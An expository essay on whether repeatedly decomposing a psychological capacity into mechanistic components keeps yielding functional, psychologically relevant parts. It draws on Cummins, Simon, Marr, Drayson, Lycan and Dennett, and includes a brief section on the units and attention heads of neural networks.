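# Repeated decomposition in mechanistic explanation: do the components stay functional and psychologically relevant?

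## Capacities, components and levels: the concepts the debate uses

A mechanistic explanation accounts for something a system can do by describing the system's parts, what each part does and how the parts work together. Physiologists explain blood circulation this way, and many psychologists and neuroscientists hope to do the same for perception, memory and language. Parts usually have parts of their own, so investigators can repeat the analysis on them. Philosophers disagree about whether these smaller parts still have functions that help explain the original ability, or whether the analysis ends in details that are true of the system but no longer explain that ability.

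The ability to recognise a friend across the street and call her by name is a *capacity*, the thing to be explained. Atkinson (1998), in *Wholes and Their Parts in Cognitive Psychology*, uses as an example the model of face processing that the psychologists Vicki Bruce and Andy Young published in 1986. The model is a diagram of boxes and arrows. One box is a memory for familiar faces, another is a memory for who people are, and another produces names. Separate boxes analyse facial expression and the visible movements of speech. The arrows show which box's output becomes another box's input.

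Face recognition can be divided further. Before anything in the head can match a face against familiar ones, something has to find the outlines of the face in the light reaching the eye. This requires, among other things, comparing brightness at neighbouring points. Nerve cells make the comparison, and they work by letting charged particles through channels in their membranes. At every step, the part described has something to do. But similar channels open and close in the nerve cells that control the gut, and it is hard to see what the opening of a channel has to do with friends in particular. The connection with recognition becomes doubtful somewhere between the memory for faces and the membrane, and the dispute is over whether it breaks, and if so, where.

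### Cummins's functional analysis

Robert Cummins gave the standard philosophical account of this style of explanation. In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) argued that the heart's pumping explains a capacity of the larger system that contains the heart. Earlier philosophers had mostly thought that a thing's function explains why the thing is there, so that pumping would explain the presence of hearts. Cummins objected that an artificial pump also circulates blood, so we cannot deduce from circulation that a heart is present.

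He contrasted two ways of explaining such a capacity. One brings the behaviour under a general law. For example, Archimedes' principle and the laws of motion explain why an object released under water rises if it weighs less than the water it displaces. The other way is *functional analysis*, which breaks a capacity *d* into other capacities *d*₁ … *d*ₙ, belonging to the system or to its components, such that exercising these in an organised way amounts to exercising *d*. "Organised" here means that someone could write the organisation down as a program or a flow chart.

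Cummins's plainest example is an assembly line in which each station has one task. The line can make its product because the workers and machines can do their tasks and do them in a certain order. A worker may have many abilities, but his function on the line is whichever ability the explanation of the line's capacity appeals to. If the line makes two products, a skill that is irrelevant to one may be his function with respect to the other. On Cummins's definition, a thing *x* has the function of φ-ing in a system *s*, relative to an analysis *A* of *s*'s capacity to ψ, if and only if *x* can φ in *s* and *A* adequately explains *s*'s capacity to ψ partly by appeal to *x*'s capacity to φ.

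The definition looks too easy to satisfy, and Cummins raised the problem himself. Every part of the circulatory system makes a sound; the sounds combine into a general circulatory noise; the heart's varying rate explains why the noise can vary in tempo. All of this is presumably true, and it explains noise by noise. His remedy was a scale. An analysis is more interesting

- the less sophisticated the analysing capacities are than the capacity under analysis,
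- the more they differ from it in type, and
- the more complex the organisation that turns them into it.

The last item, organisation, increases with the other two because more of it is needed to bridge a wider gap. An analysis that explains solving logic problems in terms of storing ones and zeros rates highly on all three. When organisation explains most of a capacity, the material matters less. This is why Cummins found it plausible that a person and a machine might solve a problem in substantially the same way, but implausible that a bell and a synthesizer making similar sounds have similar explanations.

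Cummins thought that analysis in biology should ideally continue until "pure physiology takes over", meaning that general laws cover the remaining capacities directly. He conceded that there is no sharp line. Talk of functions makes "less and less sense" as organisation matters less, so his account already allows functional description to fade as the parts get simpler. None of his three measures concerns psychology, though. An analysis of how a nerve cell fires, in terms of its channels, may score well on them as an explanation of firing and still leave open whether it adds anything to an explanation of how someone recognises a friend.

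Some analyses break a capacity into sub-tasks without identifying any parts. In Cummins's example, a person ignorant of cookery bakes a cake by following a recipe, and the whole cook does the measuring, stirring and heating. Atkinson calls this capacity analysis and keeps "functional analysis" for what components do, though Cummins's own term covers both. The difference matters because each sub-task need not have its own part. Atkinson points out that people can perceive espresso machines, coffee cups and cakes, and there is abundant evidence that they do not have a separate perceptual system for each. The relation between a functionally described capacity and the physical parts that carry it out is called *instantiation*, and it need not be one-to-one. A component with a single function may consist of widely scattered tissue, and one organ may serve several functions, as the tongue does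 in eating, tasting and talking.

### Mechanisms, and two things to ask about them

A functional analysis can leave open which physical thing has each capacity, but a description of a mechanism specifies it. Definitions of "mechanism" multiplied after the 1990s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives the minimal one that many writers have settled on: a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for that phenomenon. A part that contributes to the phenomenon in this way is a *component*, and what it does in the mechanism is its *operation*.

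Earlier definitions included two conditions that the minimal definition drops. In 2000, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver required a mechanism to produce regular changes from start to finish, and in 2005, William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen required it to perform a function. The encyclopedia illustrates the minimal definition with the greenhouse effect, which has parts (the sun, the Earth, the atmosphere), operations (radiating and trapping heat) and an arrangement, but need not serve a purpose. Finding a mechanism is therefore not enough to show that it has a function, let alone a psychological one.

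Organisation distinguishes a mechanism from a heap. The mass of a sandpile is the sum of the masses of its grains, and shuffling the grains does not change it. Povich and Craver's *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence* gives about the smallest contrasting case, two stacked toothpicks that can catapult a raisin together, though neither can do so alone.

A mechanistic explanation may describe how something came about or how a capacity works. Philosophers call the first kind etiological and the second constitutive. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, in its entry on mechanistic explanation, illustrates both with episodic memory, the memory for particular events in one's life. An etiological explanation of how children develop episodic memory will mention the growth of certain brain regions and conversations with parents. A constitutive explanation of how people encode such memories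 will name components and what they do. (Philosophers also speak of "horizontal" and "vertical" explanation, roughly explaining an event by what led to it and explaining a capacity by its components, though both words have other uses.) Repeated decomposition belongs to the constitutive kind. In the encyclopedia's example, episodic memory divides into encoding, storage and retrieval, and encoding may divide again if the brain handles the order of events differently from their location.

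### Why repeated division is feasible at all

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that in most complex natural systems, some parts depend on each other more than on the rest. If every part depended equally on every other, taking the system apart, and then taking the parts apart, would tell an investigator little. Simon made his case with a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and if the telephone rings, the unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora puts together stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. He has to complete 111 assemblies (100, then 10, then 1), but an interruption undoes only the one he is working on.

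If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Tempus finishes a watch with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 44 times in a million attempts. Hora finishes an assembly with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about nine times in ten. Tempus also loses about 100 parts' worth of work at each interruption, while Hora loses about five. Simon multiplied the ratios (1/111 for Hora's extra assemblies, 20 for the work lost and 20,000 for the attempts) and found that Tempus would take roughly 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch.

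The figure somewhat overstates Hora's advantage. It counts five parts for each of his attempts, but nine attempts in ten succeed and use all ten parts. For each finished watch, Tempus should expect to place about 2.3 million parts and Hora about 1,170, a ratio of nearly 2,000. This factor of two does not affect the argument, and Simon said not to take the number seriously when applying the parable to evolution. His point was that complex things appear far sooner where there are stable intermediate forms to build from, so the complex things we find will tend to have parts within parts.

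He called the resulting structure *near-decomposability*, meaning that interactions within a subsystem are much stronger than interactions between subsystems. His example is a building with perfectly insulating outer walls, good but imperfect insulation between rooms, and flimsy partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, then after some hours each room is nearly uniform inside, while the rooms still differ from one another. After several days the whole building is at one temperature. Heat flows from cubicle *i* to cubicle *j* at a rate *r*ᵢⱼ per degree of difference. In a table of these rates, with the cubicles grouped by room, the large entries are in square blocks along the diagonal, and the entries elsewhere are zero or small.

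In any system with such a table, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others over short periods, so an investigator can study one room while ignoring the rest of the building. Over long periods, each subsystem depends on the others only in an aggregate way. These two properties make repeated division workable, since the same treatment applies to rooms, then to cubicles, then to whatever the cubicles contain. They also give a reason to stop dividing, because once the temperature within each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building, and readings from the cubicles add nothing. Simon thought the choice of where to stop was "somewhat arbitrary" in most natural systems. Biologists, for example, may treat a cell as elementary in one study and a protein molecule in another.

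The parable gives a reason to expect near decomposability in general, but it does not establish that any particular system is nearly decomposable. Simon observed that very few of all conceivable systems have the property, though he thought it common in nature. Povich and Craver accept his general conclusion but note that some mechanisms have no intermediate structure. A regular network of simple nodes, for example, may have none between the behaviour of the whole and the activity of the individual nodes.

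### Levels of composition and levels of analysis

"Level" has two senses that are easily confused. In the sense Povich and Craver defend, a thing is at a lower level than a whole if it is a component of that whole. A horse's parts are at a lower level than the horse only if they contribute to something the horse does. Such levels are local to a mechanism. It makes no sense to ask whether hippocampi (brain structures that matter for memory) are at a higher or lower level than horses in general, because the two are not components of one mechanism. Components are no larger than their wholes, but size alone does not determine level, because many small things are not components of the whole being considered.

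The other sense comes from the vision scientist David Marr. By the early 1970s, physiologists recording from single brain cells had found cells that respond to edges, and even some that seemed to respond to hands. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, Marr recalled growing uneasy with these results, because finding a hand-detector did not explain how to build one or why a visual system would need one. He had the same complaint about his own theory of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in learning movements. Even if the theory was correct, it did not explain how to program a mechanical arm. He concluded that a full understanding also needs an account of the task, independent of the machinery that performs it.

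Marr illustrates the levels with a supermarket cash register. The most abstract level describes what the register computes and why. It adds, because the rules we find fair for combining prices, such as that buying nothing costs nothing, are the rules of addition. The next level specifies a way of writing numbers and a procedure for adding them, and the last describes the physical device. In the University of Edinburgh course page *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, the procedure is to add the least significant digits first and carry when the sum exceeds nine, and the device is made of wires and transistors. The same addition could be done by a different procedure, and the same procedure could run on different hardware.

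All three descriptions apply to the same cash register. Going from "it adds" to "it carries digits" changes the description but does not by itself move from a whole to a part, as opening the case and pointing at one circuit does. Povich and Craver reserve "mechanistic level" for parts and wholes and treat Marr's levels as descriptions of one whole. The two schemes can be combined, since Marr's questions apply to a single circuit in the register as well as to the whole register. According to the entry on levels of analysis in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, mechanists have complained that strictly separating Marr's levels underrates how far explanations in neuroscience mix them. That complaint is about how independently one can study Marr's levels, and it does not undermine the distinction between them and mechanistic levels.

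### Having a function and having a psychologically relevant one

Blood flow to the brain increases while people perform mental tasks. The vessels involved have a function: they deliver oxygen, which helps explain how the circulatory system keeps tissue alive. But as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out in its discussion of mechanisms, it does not follow that changes in blood flow explain how people perform the task. The fact that the task depends on blood flow is not enough either. Without blood, recognition stops, but so does nearly everything else, and the oxygen supply does not help explain how a person tells a friend from a stranger.

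The memory for familiar faces in Bruce and Young's model is a different case. If the model is right, this component matches the face in view against faces already known, which is part of the answer to that question. This makes it a *psychologically relevant component*, one whose described role helps to explain a psychological capacity.

Cummins's definition makes the contrast easy to state because it ties each function to a particular capacity. The vessels have a function relative to an analysis of circulation, and the face memory has one relative to an analysis of recognition. The definition also means that no part can be permanently ruled psychologically irrelevant. The heart's thumping is a standard example of an effect that is not a function, but Cummins remarked that if some psychological disposition turned out to depend on that noise, nobody would find it odd to say that the heart functions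 as a noise-maker. He considered glial cells, which surround and support nerve cells, an open case. They are certainly part of the brain, but he thought that whether they belong to the nervous system or merely assist it depends on whether their capacities help explain how an animal responds to stimuli and coordinates its movements.

Some philosophers want a less relative notion of function. Atkinson, who otherwise draws heavily on Cummins, prefers one grounded in evolution. That would change which parts count as having functions, but it would not by itself make a part's function psychological, since the brain's blood vessels also have an evolutionary history. The claim that decomposition always ends in parts with functions is therefore weaker than the claim that it always ends in parts whose functions matter to psychology. Someone who describes each part as a homunculus, a little agent with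 a simpler task than the whole, still has to show that the task bears on the capacity being explained.

### The parts of an artificial neural network

Artificial neural networks give the dispute an unusual test case, because an investigator can read and alter every number inside one. A network consists of many simple *units*. Each unit takes in numbers *x*₁ … *x*ₙ, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds the results together with a constant *b*, and applies a simple fixed function *f*:

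*a* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

A common choice of *f* changes negative sums to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output *a* is the unit's *activity*. Units are arranged in *layers*, and the activity of one layer is the input to the next. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to improve the network's outputs, and nobody assigns a role to any particular unit. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activity changes with each input.

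Most language models use a design called the transformer, which adds another kind of part, the *attention head*. The model splits text into words or pieces of words and keeps a long list of numbers for each position in the text, which every layer updates. For each position, an attention head computes how much to draw on that position and each earlier one, then adds a mixture of their information, weighted accordingly, to the position's list. For instance, a head might bring information about a name to a later "she". Each layer contains many heads working in parallel, usually followed by a block of ordinary units.

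Engineers build networks from units, heads and layers, but these may not be the parts that explain what a trained network can do. Researchers therefore also look for *features*, which are patterns of activity that seem to represent something, and *circuits*, which are connected sets of components that seem to produce a particular behaviour. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on levels, researchers who apply Marr's scheme to deep networks place the architecture at the level of procedure and the computer chips at the level of physical material. On that reading, comparing a unit with a nerve cell needs some care, because a unit is a step in a calculation and a nerve cell is a piece of tissue. The same network can run on different chips without any change in its units or weights.

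## What "horizontal" and "vertical" mean in this debate

Philosophers who write about decomposition often sort explanations, or relations between things, into "horizontal" and "vertical" ones. The words refer to directions on a diagram, but different writers have different diagrams in mind. An example from mental arithmetic shows where the diagrams differ. A teacher asks a pupil to multiply 27 by 32 in her head, and after some seconds she answers "864". Suppose she uses the method schools teach for multiplying on paper. She starts by multiplying 27 by the 2 in 32. Since 2 × 7 is 14, she keeps the 4 and carries the 1. Then 2 × 2 is 4, and the carried 1 makes it 5, so she gets 54. The 3 in 32 stands for thirty, and multiplying by it in the same way gives 810. Finally, she adds 54 and 810 column by column (4 + 0, 5 + 1, and the 8 alone) to get 864.

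### Explaining an event and explaining a capacity

In *The uses and abuses of the personal/subpersonal distinction*, Drayson (2012) says that a horizontal explanation explains a particular, dated event by citing earlier events, usually its causes. For example, the window broke because someone threw a stone. A vertical explanation explains a feature of a thing, often a capacity, by citing the thing's parts. For example, glass shatters in its characteristic way because of its molecular structure. Drayson takes the names from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. They reflect the habit of drawing causes on a line from past to present, and large things above small ones. Bermúdez (2005) also has a section on the two terms in his introduction to the philosophy of psychology. According to a review in Metapsychology, the main problem the book addresses is how everyday explanations of people connect with explanations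 of the processing inside them.

The pupil said "864" when she did because the teacher had asked, she wanted to give the right answer, and she had come to believe that it was 864. This is a horizontal explanation. A vertical explanation of why she is able to multiply two-digit numbers at all might mention a part of her that retrieves the products of single digits and another that briefly holds a carried digit.

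Drayson uses "horizontal" and "vertical" to classify explanations, not the relations in the world that would make them true, so a false explanation can still be horizontal or vertical. For that reason, she presents the distinction as a more neutral version of the one between etiological and constitutive explanation.

### Causes inside a mechanism, and what the mechanism makes up

Molina Marchese (2026), in *The Reductive Roots of Mechanistic Explanations*, applies the words to relations instead. Causation among the parts of a small mechanism, all at one level, is horizontal, and the relation between a mechanism and the phenomenon it makes up is vertical. Molina Marchese argues that mechanistic explanations remain reductive even when they combine both relations, because they identify types of mental phenomena with types of mechanism.

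For the horizontal relation, the paper cites *The Metaphysics of Constitutive Mechanistic Phenomena* by Kaiser and Krickel (2016), whose own terms, "etiological" and "constitutive", do not quite match "horizontal" and "vertical". For Kaiser and Krickel, the mechanism in an etiological explanation runs before the phenomenon it causes. But causal steps inside a mechanism can also happen during the phenomenon. Calcium ions leave their store in a muscle fibre while the fibre is contracting, and Kaiser and Krickel count their release as part of what constitutes the contraction. A causal step that is horizontal for Molina Marchese can therefore belong to an explanation that is vertical for Drayson. In the pupil's case, retrieving 14 causes storing a 1 at the same level, and this causal step is also part of how her components multiply.

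Under Kaiser and Krickel's test for constitution, everything in a constitutive mechanism happens during the phenomenon, and most of its components lie inside the thing whose behaviour needs explaining. They say "most" because some ions outside a nerve cell belong to the mechanism by which it fires. The same activity can pass this test for one phenomenon and fail it for another. In their example, the steps by which a cell makes a protein cause the finished protein to exist, and they constitute the process of making it. Likewise, what went on in the pupil's head between question and answer caused her to have the answer and constituted her working it out. Whether that activity is horizontal or vertical depends on which of the two someone wants to explain.

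Kaiser and Krickel also disagree with Drayson about what a constitutive explanation explains. Her standard case is a capacity, but they deny that a mechanism can constitute a capacity. They adopt other mechanists' view that a mechanism consists of things that are actually going on. The pupil keeps her ability to multiply while she is asleep, when no multiplying is going on. Their own example is fragile glass. A good explanation of its fragility is that the bonds between its molecules break easily, which is another disposition, not an activity. Saying that the bonds do break when something strikes the glass would explain a particular break rather than the fragility.

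Kaiser and Krickel concede that a philosopher who lets mechanisms include dispositions would reject the argument. Even if mechanisms exclude dispositions, the argument poses only a limited problem for explaining capacities. An account of how the pupil multiplied this morning also explains her ability to multiply, provided she has the same parts, organised in the same way, on other days.

Molina Marchese also observes that the same small mechanism can help make up several different phenomena, which matters more for psychology. A complete list of what a part causes at its own level would therefore not show which capacities it helps to explain. The same caution applies to diagrams of artificial networks. They often show layers as a stack, but moving up the stack follows a causal sequence rather than going from parts to wholes.

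### Analysing a capacity and saying what instantiates it

Cummins's contrast between analysing a capacity and saying what instantiates it also fits on a diagram, with the steps of a procedure running across the page and the machinery for each step underneath. His terms are "functional analysis" and "componential analysis". He developed the approach at book length in *The Nature of Psychological Explanation* (1983). His later paper *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"* uses the multiplication example above. His capacity to multiply 27 by 32, he wrote, analyses into the capacities to multiply 2 by 7, to add 5 and 1, and so on. But as far as anyone knows, these are capacities of the whole person, like the steps in baking a cake, and not of his components.

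Conversely, he expected that taking apart a computer, and probably a brain, would typically reveal components with capacities that appear nowhere in the analysis of what the whole can do. The steps in such an analysis therefore only loosely constrain what parts the system has.

Cummins still thought that an analysis must arrive at capacities that we can explain by examining the system itself. Otherwise, we have no reason to believe that it describes how *this* system does the task. He gave the example of multiplying machines. One uses the school method, while another adds repeatedly, so it would calculate 27 × 32 by adding up thirty-two 27s. Both give 864, but the repeated adder takes about twice as long to multiply a number by 24 as by 12. The school method takes about the same time for both, because its speed depends on how many digits the multiplier has. An experimenter could therefore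 tell the machines apart by timing them, without opening either.

Cummins then added a machine that also computes how long a repeated adder would take and delays its answers to match. Timing its answers might not expose it, but disabling the part that produces the delays might, as might trying numbers so large that computing the delay takes too long. Timing can support an analysis of how the pupil multiplies, but an analysis that fits her timing may still be wrong.

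The parts and the steps may also call for different specialists. Hardcastle (2018), reviewing *Explanation and Integration in Mind and Brain Science*, describes a chapter by Martin Roth and Cummins on regularities such as Fitts's law, the trade-off between speed and accuracy in skilled movement. Roth and Cummins observe that once investigators ask why such a regularity holds, the work spreads across disciplines that need different assumptions and ways of representing the problem.

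### One multiplication under three sets of labels

The table classifies four statements about the pupil. The second and fourth assume, for illustration, that she has components for recalling products and storing digits.

| Statement | Drayson | Molina Marchese | Cummins |
|---|---|---|---|
| She said "864" because the teacher asked her. | horizontal | neither, since the cause lies outside the mechanism | neither |
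| The component that recalls 14 triggers the one that stores the 1. | vertical, if it helps explain her ability | horizontal | analysis, with a part assigned to each step |
| Multiplying 27 by 32 consists of multiplying 2 by 7, adding 5 and 1, and so on. | unclear | neither | analysis |
| Certain nerve cells together do the recalling. | vertical | vertical | instantiation |

Everyone puts the nerve cells at the bottom of the diagram, but they disagree about the steps of the procedure. The third statement is hard to classify under Drayson's definitions because it explains a capacity, as vertical explanations do, but mentions no part of the pupil. Drayson allows for such analyses, though she adds that most computational psychology begins by dividing the person into functional components. A theory that lists only steps can easily remain psychological, but it has not yet decomposed the person.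 Keeping the theory psychological becomes difficult when it assigns the steps to parts.

### Drayson's dilemma

Drayson uses the terms "horizontal" and "vertical" to explain the distinction Daniel Dennett introduced in 1969 between personal and subpersonal explanation. Personal explanation is the everyday, horizontal kind, which explains what a whole person does by what she believed and wanted. Subpersonal explanation is vertical because it explains what a person can do by what her parts do, and it tries to remain psychological by describing those parts in psychological terms. Philosophers long doubted that an explanation could be both vertical and psychological, and Drayson presents this doubt as a dilemma about vocabulary.

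One option is to describe the pupil's parts as a physiologist would, as brain regions, cells and the chemicals that pass between them. These parts can explain her reflexes, but it is hard to see how they explain her arithmetic. That may be only because nobody has worked it out yet. Philosophers in the tradition of Ludwig Wittgenstein and Gilbert Ryle make a stronger claim, that explaining psychological concepts by non-psychological ones changes the subject. Cummins traces the worry to Leibniz, who imagined enlarging a thinking machine until someone could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing one another and nothing to explain a perception. For Cummins, the problem is that observing a brain yields data in the wrong vocabulary, which nobody yet knows how to match to beliefs and desires.

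The other option is to describe the parts in psychological terms and say that one part of the pupil *remembers* that 2 × 7 is 14 while another *decides* to carry the 1. This invites the charge of a *mereological fallacy*, the mistake of ascribing to a part something that only the whole can have. The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker made this charge in 2003. In a passage that Drayson quotes, they held that psychological predicates apply "essentially to the whole living animal, not to its parts". On their view, saying that the pupil's brain has forgotten the product is as senseless as saying that it remembers it, so no experiment on her brain could show which is true.

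Kaiser and Krickel extend the charge to all mechanisms. Rats can learn to find a platform in a tank of water, but they argue that the rat finds the platform, not its spatial-memory mechanism. When a volume of gas cools, its molecules slow down, but what cools is the gas, not the slowing. These examples make the principle look sensible, but they also show its limits. Many descriptions apply to both a whole and its parts. A car moves, for example, and so do its wheels. Bennett and Hacker therefore also need to claim that remembering, like cooling and unlike moving, applies only to the whole.

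Dennett denied that further claim in a reply published in 2007. Wittgenstein himself had written that we can ascribe sensations to a human being and to whatever behaves like one. Dennett argued that parts of brains do things strikingly like guessing, deciding and jumping to conclusions. He considered this a surprising empirical discovery, and thought the likeness was enough to "warrant stretching ordinary usage". According to Drayson, psychologists had been stretching it this way since the 1960s, when they began to apply functional analysis to the mind.

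The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Bennett and Hacker describe what the words mean now, while Dennett proposes an extension, which their description cannot rule out. But anyone who extends a word has to say what it means in its new use. If "remembers that 2 × 7 is 14", said of a part, means that the part delivers 14 when it receives 2 and 7, then the sentence makes sense and may well be true. It would also be true of a printed multiplication table with a pointer. In this use, "remembers" covers the part's contribution to the arithmetic but leaves out most of what remembering involves in a person.

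Dennett's licence is also limited, because it depends on likeness. Something that retrieves a stored product is a little like a person recalling one, but a channel in a cell membrane is not like a person doing anything. Drayson accepts that psychological terms will eventually no longer be used. On her account, the parts become less intelligent at each division until biological or mechanical laws suffice to explain them. Philosophers usually discuss this descent as the solution to a regress of homunculi. The mereological charge is instead about whether it makes sense to describe a part in psychological terms, and Drayson points out that a description can make sense without explaining anything.

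Drayson also separates the subpersonal from the unconscious. Freud's unconscious wishes belong to the whole person and arguably explain her behaviour by what came before it, so they figure in personal explanations. Conversely, a subpersonal explanation may refer to a state of which the person is fully aware. If believing something consists in having a certain internal representation, as the philosopher Jerry Fodor held, the state in which the pupil's memory component holds the 1 may be her remembering the 1, and the personal and subpersonal explanations would then refer to the same state. Drayson distinguishes two kinds of explanation, and she thinks that philosophers who speak of "subpersonal states" are usually making a different distinction, which Stephen Stich drew in 1978. Stich contrasted beliefs with *subdoxastic* states, which carry information that a person can neither report nor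 reason with. Drayson's examples include the early stages of vision, where, on current theories, the visual system converts light intensities into information about surfaces and edges. Nobody has beliefs about the equations involved, but the conversion is part of how people see. A component can therefore be psychologically relevant without matching an everyday mental state.

### Which contrast bears on repeated decomposition

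Neither Drayson's pair of labels nor Molina Marchese's distinguishes psychological decomposition from any other kind. Repeated decomposition is a form of vertical explanation in Drayson's sense, but so is an explanation of how the kidneys filter blood. Molina Marchese's contrast is just as general, since livers and clocks also have parts that cause things and together constitute a whole.

Cummins's contrast comes closer. Each time an investigator divides a component of the pupil, we can ask whether the smaller part's capacity is a step in multiplying or part of the machinery that carries out a step. Storing the carried 1 is a step, because a pupil who had no way to store it would have to multiply by another method. The opening of channels in the cells that store it is machinery, and would presumably happen in much the same way if she were holding a telephone number in mind. The channels still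 have a function relative to an analysis of how a nerve cell fires, so functional description can continue well past the last step in the arithmetic.

The line is less clear when we want to explain how the pupil performs as well as the fact that she can multiply. Cummins treats the time a repeated adder takes as a side effect of how it multiplies, not as part of its capacity to multiply. Suppose the pupil makes mistakes because the carried digit fades from her memory after a few seconds, and the behaviour of certain channels explains why it fades so fast. The channels would still not be a step in multiplying, but they would explain something that psychologists study. Whether they are psychologically relevant then depends on whether a theory of her arithmetic has to explain her mistakes.

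## The view that decomposition stays functional all the way down

The philosopher William Lycan held that however far we divide a psychological capacity, each part has a job in something larger and consists of smaller parts with jobs of their own, so we never reach parts that are mere material. He called this approach *homuncular functionalism* because it describes the parts as homunculi, little agents that each do some of the work. Its defenders must first answer the old complaint that positing little agents in the head explains nothing.

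### The regress and the way out of it

Gilbert Ryle objected in 1949 to what he called the intellectualist legend, the idea that people act intelligently by first consulting rules in their minds. People can also consult a rule intelligently or stupidly, so the consultation would need a further consultation, and so on without end. The textbook chapter *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* applies the same objection to a standard model of memory, which divides memory into sensory registers, a primary memory and a secondary memory, because how each of these works must then be explained. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner warned in 1950 that people who attribute behaviour to a mental event tend to forget that the event needs explaining too.

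In 1968, Jerry Fodor defended little agents with a deliberately silly theory of how we tie our shoes (reproduced in Brad Pasanek's online collection *The Mind is a Metaphor*). A little man in the head keeps a library. When someone intends to tie his shoes, the little man fetches the volume *Tying One's Shoes* and reads that he should take the left free end of the lace in the left hand. He presses a button labelled with that instruction, and wheels, cogs and levers move the hand. He works through the instructions until he reads "end", then puts the book back.

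The obvious objection is that the little man needs whatever faculties people use to read and obey instructions. Fodor replied that the explanatory power of his theory lay in the instructions, and that the little man was only a "representative pro tem", a temporary stand-in for faculties not yet specified (in Pasanek, 2011). Fodor also suggested how to begin replacing him. In his example, the little man telephones a shop foreman in charge of grasping shoelaces, who supervises workers. One worker searches the input for traces of shoelace, and another bends the fingers of the left hand (in Pasanek, 2011). None of them has the job of being intelligent. Fodor likewise wrote that the library has a pamphlet on speaking Latin but none on speaking Latin fluently, because the fluent speaker does the same thing better (in Pasanek, 2011).

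The psychologist Fred Attneave explained in 1961 why a series of homunculi need not be infinite. In passages quoted in Nizami's *Reductionism ad absurdum* (2017), he says that a regress arises only if we make the homunculus do everything. Homunculi may sit one inside another, provided each has some functions that the next smaller one lacks. If the largest has *n* functions and each smaller one has at least one fewer, there can be at most *n* of them. Nizami objects that neurons cannot sit inside other neurons, but Attneave needs only groups of neurons with smaller groups inside them. Attneave's condition, though, limits the number of homunculi without limiting how clever they are. The smallest might have a single function as demanding as understanding English, so an explanation makes progress only if the remaining tasks also become easier.

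Daniel Dennett added this requirement in *Brainstorms* (1978), in a passage he later quotes in his essay *Competition in the brain* (2008). Suppose a programmer wants a computer to understand questions in English. The first design divides the computer into evaluators, rememberers, discriminators and overseers, all fairly intelligent. Another round might assign the tasks of recognising that a sentence is a question and telling its subject from its predicate. The programmer continues until the homunculi only add, subtract or pick the larger of two numbers, and a machine can replace them. For example, the first of two binary digits is larger exactly when it is 1 and the second is 0, which a pair of switches can detect. For longer numbers of equal length, the machine can compare digits from the left and stop at the first difference, without any part of it having to know what a number is.

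This answers Ryle and Skinner, because the analysis ends with nothing mental left to explain. But an analysis of a particular human capacity may not reach that point, since someone still has to find the simpler tasks and show that the system performs them.

### Function and structure at every level

In his 1987 book *Consciousness*, Lycan added that the machinery that eventually replaces Dennett's homunculi is functional too. Johnson (2009), in *An Account of the Relationship between Psychological Capacities and Neurobiological Activities*, sets out Lycan's view in order to criticise it. Lycan arranged nature in levels by composition, with organisms above cells, cells above molecules and molecules above atoms. An entity at one level has a function, which is its job in the larger thing, and a structure, which consists of smaller things. Each of those smaller things also has a function in the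 entity and a structure one level further down. So "function" and "structure" are relative terms, like "parent" and "child". A nerve cell is part of a brain circuit's structure and also has a function in the circuit. On this view, it is a mistake to say that psychology studies functions while neuroscience studies mere structure.

How far down decomposition stays functional depends on what counts as a function. Lycan meant a purpose established by natural selection. Selection shaped the eye and its light-sensitive proteins, but not carbon atoms. He replied that purposiveness comes in degrees and declines on the way down, so the jobs of the smallest homunculi are better described in mechanical terms than as purposes. That is reasonable, but "functional all the way down" then relies on a weaker sense of "function" near the bottom. A carbon atom can have a function in Cummins's sense, since an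 analysis of the protein may appeal to what the atom does. Lycan's claim is easy to grant in that sense, but we learn little about psychology from it.

His bolder claim was that the hierarchy of homunculi is part of the hierarchy of nature. He placed psychological capacities just below the whole organism and several levels above nerve cells. If he was right, a psychologist who keeps dividing a capacity into simpler ones will eventually be describing nerve cells, without changing method.

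### An invented face recogniser

Lycan illustrated the descent with a made-up device for recognising faces. It starts only when the input is a view of a face from the front, left or right. A *viewpoint locator* identifies the view, and an *analyser* uses this to encode the face's features. A *librarian* compares the code with codes in memory and, if one matches, reads the identification tag attached to it. A *public relations officer* receives the tag and instructs a motor subroutine, which speaks the name.

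The analyser might consist of a projector that casts a grid onto the face and a scanner that encodes each square as 0 or 1. The scanner might consist of a light meter and a part that outputs 0 or 1 depending on how dark the square is. The light meter uses photosensitive chemicals. The table lists what each part does and something it could explain about recognition if people worked this way.

| Part | Job in the recogniser | What it could explain |
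|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint locator | tells front, left and right views apart | why a face seen from above goes unrecognised |
| Librarian | compares the code with stored codes | why a friend gets a name and a stranger does not |
| Scanner | turns each square into 0 or 1 | which people the system mixes up |
| Light meter | measures the brightness of a square | why recognition fails in dim light |
| Photosensitive chemicals | change when light strikes them | how the meter measures brightness |

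The middle column describes a job in every row, so the description is still functional at the bottom. The last column changes more from row to row. A grid of ten squares by ten would allow 2¹⁰⁰ codes, about 10³⁰, which is far more than there are people. Even so, two people get the same code if their faces don't differ enough to change any square from light to dark. The scanner therefore explains a particular pattern of mistakes about faces. The light meter also explains mistakes, because more squares count as dark in the evening and the code changes. But if reading uses the same meter, the meter explains trouble with street signs equally well. The chemicals are connected with faces only in that they explain how the meter works.

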